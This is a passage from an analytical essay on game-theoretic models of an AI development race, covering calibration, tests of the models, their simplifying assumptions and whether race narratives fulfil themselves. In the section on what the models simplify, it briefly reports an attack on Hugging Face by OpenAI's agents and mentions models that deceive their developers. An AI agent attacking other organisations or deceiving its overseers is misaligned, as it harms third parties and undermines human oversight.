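| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |

Halving the contest's sensitivity has the same effect as halving the prize's share, because only their product matters. The 50% target therefore cannot show whether labs are competing fiercely for a small prize or less fiercely for a large one.

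Economists had a similar argument about calibration after Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott advocated it for macroeconomics in 1982. In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, Hansen and Heckman (1996) doubted that estimates for such models were readily available. They wanted economists to report routinely how uncertain the parameters were and how much the results depended on the model's design. Gan does much of this, and labels inputs as imposed, assumed or fitted. But because the main targets are illustrative, varying them shows how the model behaves but doesn't show how likely each result is.

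Hansen and Heckman also suggested using calibration to find important gaps in knowledge. In Gan's model, two of the most important gaps are how much a head start is worth and how productive safety research is.

A real test needs evidence that was not used to build or fit the model. Gan's fitted contest implies that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals would win 55% of the time. Researchers could estimate the value of a head start from earlier technology markets, put it into the model and compare the predicted research spending with what labs actually spend. If head starts mattered half as much, the model would predict spending of 8%, and actual spending of 50% would count against it.

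Fernández Domingos and Han used their race experiment to test a prediction about risk levels that they had registered in advance, and the prediction failed. They then built an evolutionary model, choosing its four strategies after seeing that players responded to their rivals' moves and adjusting its randomness to fit the data. To test that model, they could keep its settings and predict behaviour at a new risk level, such as 30%. A model that closely fits existing data can easily fail such a test. Richardson's equations, for example, matched military spending before the First World War but did poorly with most later rivalries.

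Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine (2016), in *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models*, argue that process tracing can be just as important as statistics for testing a model. Process tracing means following the steps of a decision, for example through documents and interviews, to see whether they match the model's explanation. It suits AI races because there are too few leading companies for much statistical analysis. To test the 2013 model, an investigator could check whether a leading company estimated its lead before deciding how long to test a system. If the company never considered its rivals, the model's explanation would be wrong even if its prediction of a short test was right.

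### What the models simplify

Some results depend on a formula that the modeller chose to simplify the analysis. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, for example, each advance raises a firm's profit by the same percentage, however advanced the firm already is. Under this assumption, a danger too small to slow the firms at the start may never slow them. If each advance instead added the same amount of money, the percentage gain would shrink as profits grew, and the same danger could eventually lead the firms to slow down.

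Many race models also have one finish line and one winner. Suppose instead that two companies compete over ten generations of AI, each worth a tenth of the total prize, and that a catastrophe would destroy past winnings as well as future ones. A company that expects to win half of the other generations can expect 0.55 of the total prize if it wins this one and 0.45 if it loses. This is equivalent to an enmity of about 0.18, even if the loser of each generation gets nothing from it. In the 2013 model with no information and μ = 1, both companies would then take full precautions, compared with half precautions in a single race at full enmity.

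A model that treats a state as one person leaves out disagreements inside it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important members of the Biden administration worried that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. An AI adviser in the Trump White House called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. No single level of enmity describes both groups, and an election can change which group makes the decisions.

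In most of the models, a catastrophe ends everything and no smaller accident can happen. Bova and colleagues point out that the 2013 payoffs could also represent a disaster from which society recovers, provided it hurts every company equally, for example by leading to a complete ban. Those payoffs do not represent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which left the industry running and led rivals to discuss slowing down.

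A single number for safety can also be misleading. One company might be good at preventing theft but bad at detecting deception by its models, while another has the opposite strengths. A race model could give both the same safety level. But theft from the second company could help a rival catch up, which would change the race.

Even if all its assumptions are right, a model may not predict what will happen. In the middle range of both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint and racing are both equilibria. Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing between equilibria, but different rules can select different ones. If both racers are like the worried racer in the earlier example, a rule that picks the outcome better for everyone selects the joint pause. But each would lose more by pausing alone than gain by pausing alongside its rival, so a rule that picks the less risky choice selects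 racing. Dekel reports a similar complaint by the game theorist Ken Binmore, that such rules start from assumptions that all sound reasonable but lead to contradictory conclusions.

Myerson (1992) argues that predicting which equilibrium people will play may require drawing on social psychology and cultural anthropology as well as analyzing incentives. What people say about a race could therefore affect whether it happens.

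### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that describing AI development as a race is itself risky, because it may encourage developers to cut corners on safety and may make conflict more likely. They look for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. Partly because of these concerns, Bova and colleagues mostly write about "competition" instead of a race.

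A race narrative could be self-fulfilling. The worried racer pauses only if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will pause too. Suppose it is 75% sure at first, but repeated warnings about the rival lower this to 60%. It then races, which gives the rival a reason to race too, and the warnings come true even though neither side's payoffs have changed. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) also warns that the race narrative may be self-fulfilling even if it is inaccurate.

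Transformer gives some evidence that the race narrative is exaggerated. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. China's main plan for applying AI does not mention AGI, and its government has not pooled the country's computing power for such a project. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the American AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

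That remark fits the idea of a self-fulfilling narrative, but it is one person's account and does not show that Chinese policy changed. The sources also overlap, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his conclusion about who promotes the narrative.

Ignoring rivalry would also be a mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) criticises loose talk of arms races but calls vigilance about China and Russia essential. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), says that a race to AGI does exist, mainly among US companies. A government that overlooked this might expect too much from one company's restraint.

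The harm done by the race narrative depends partly on the game. A false warning about the rival changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it can turn a pause into a race. Talk of a race can also affect policy more directly. Abiri argues that it has loosened rules at home and left international initiatives as toothless statements of principle. These effects are a reason to specify who is competing and for what, since evidence of a race between American companies is not evidence that China's government has joined it.

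### What a simple model makes visible

In *Models-As-Fables*, Johnson rejects the usual justification for formal models in political science, that they produce predictions for researchers to test. He thinks political scientists don't actually use models this way, and compares models to fables. The comparison suits many race models, but it also suggests a weakness, because a writer can invent a fable for almost any moral. For example, the states in Tan's model rush to deploy a dangerous system, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back.

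Formal models have an advantage over fables because a reader can find the assumption that produces the moral. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) argue that economic theory can help expose weaknesses in arguments as well as make predictions. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, for example, argues without a formal model that AGI gives the first country to build it such a large advantage that the United States and China are under pressure to launch unsafe systems. It contrasts this with a normal market, where nobody would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding.

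The game between two equal racers can show what this argument depends on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% whether one country races or both do. If the rival is certain to race, racing is the better choice. If the rival would pause, racing is worth 0.5, while pausing is worth 0.5 at full enmity and more at any lower enmity. A huge first-mover advantage is therefore not enough to justify racing. The rival must also be likely to race, a condition that a reader of the verbal argument could easily miss.

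Formal arguments are also easier to correct. Emery-Xu and colleagues published both their formula for private information and the rules of their contest, so anyone could compare the two and see that they don't match.

These benefits are greatest when a model is small. Patty (2025), a political scientist, advises students to keep their models as simple as possible. Extra features can make a race more realistic, but each one usually needs another number. The 2013 model has three inputs: the number of teams, their enmity and the range of their capabilities. Gan's baseline has 16 inputs that are targets or assumptions. A reader can vary three inputs by hand and see which one is responsible for a result, but this is much harder with 16.
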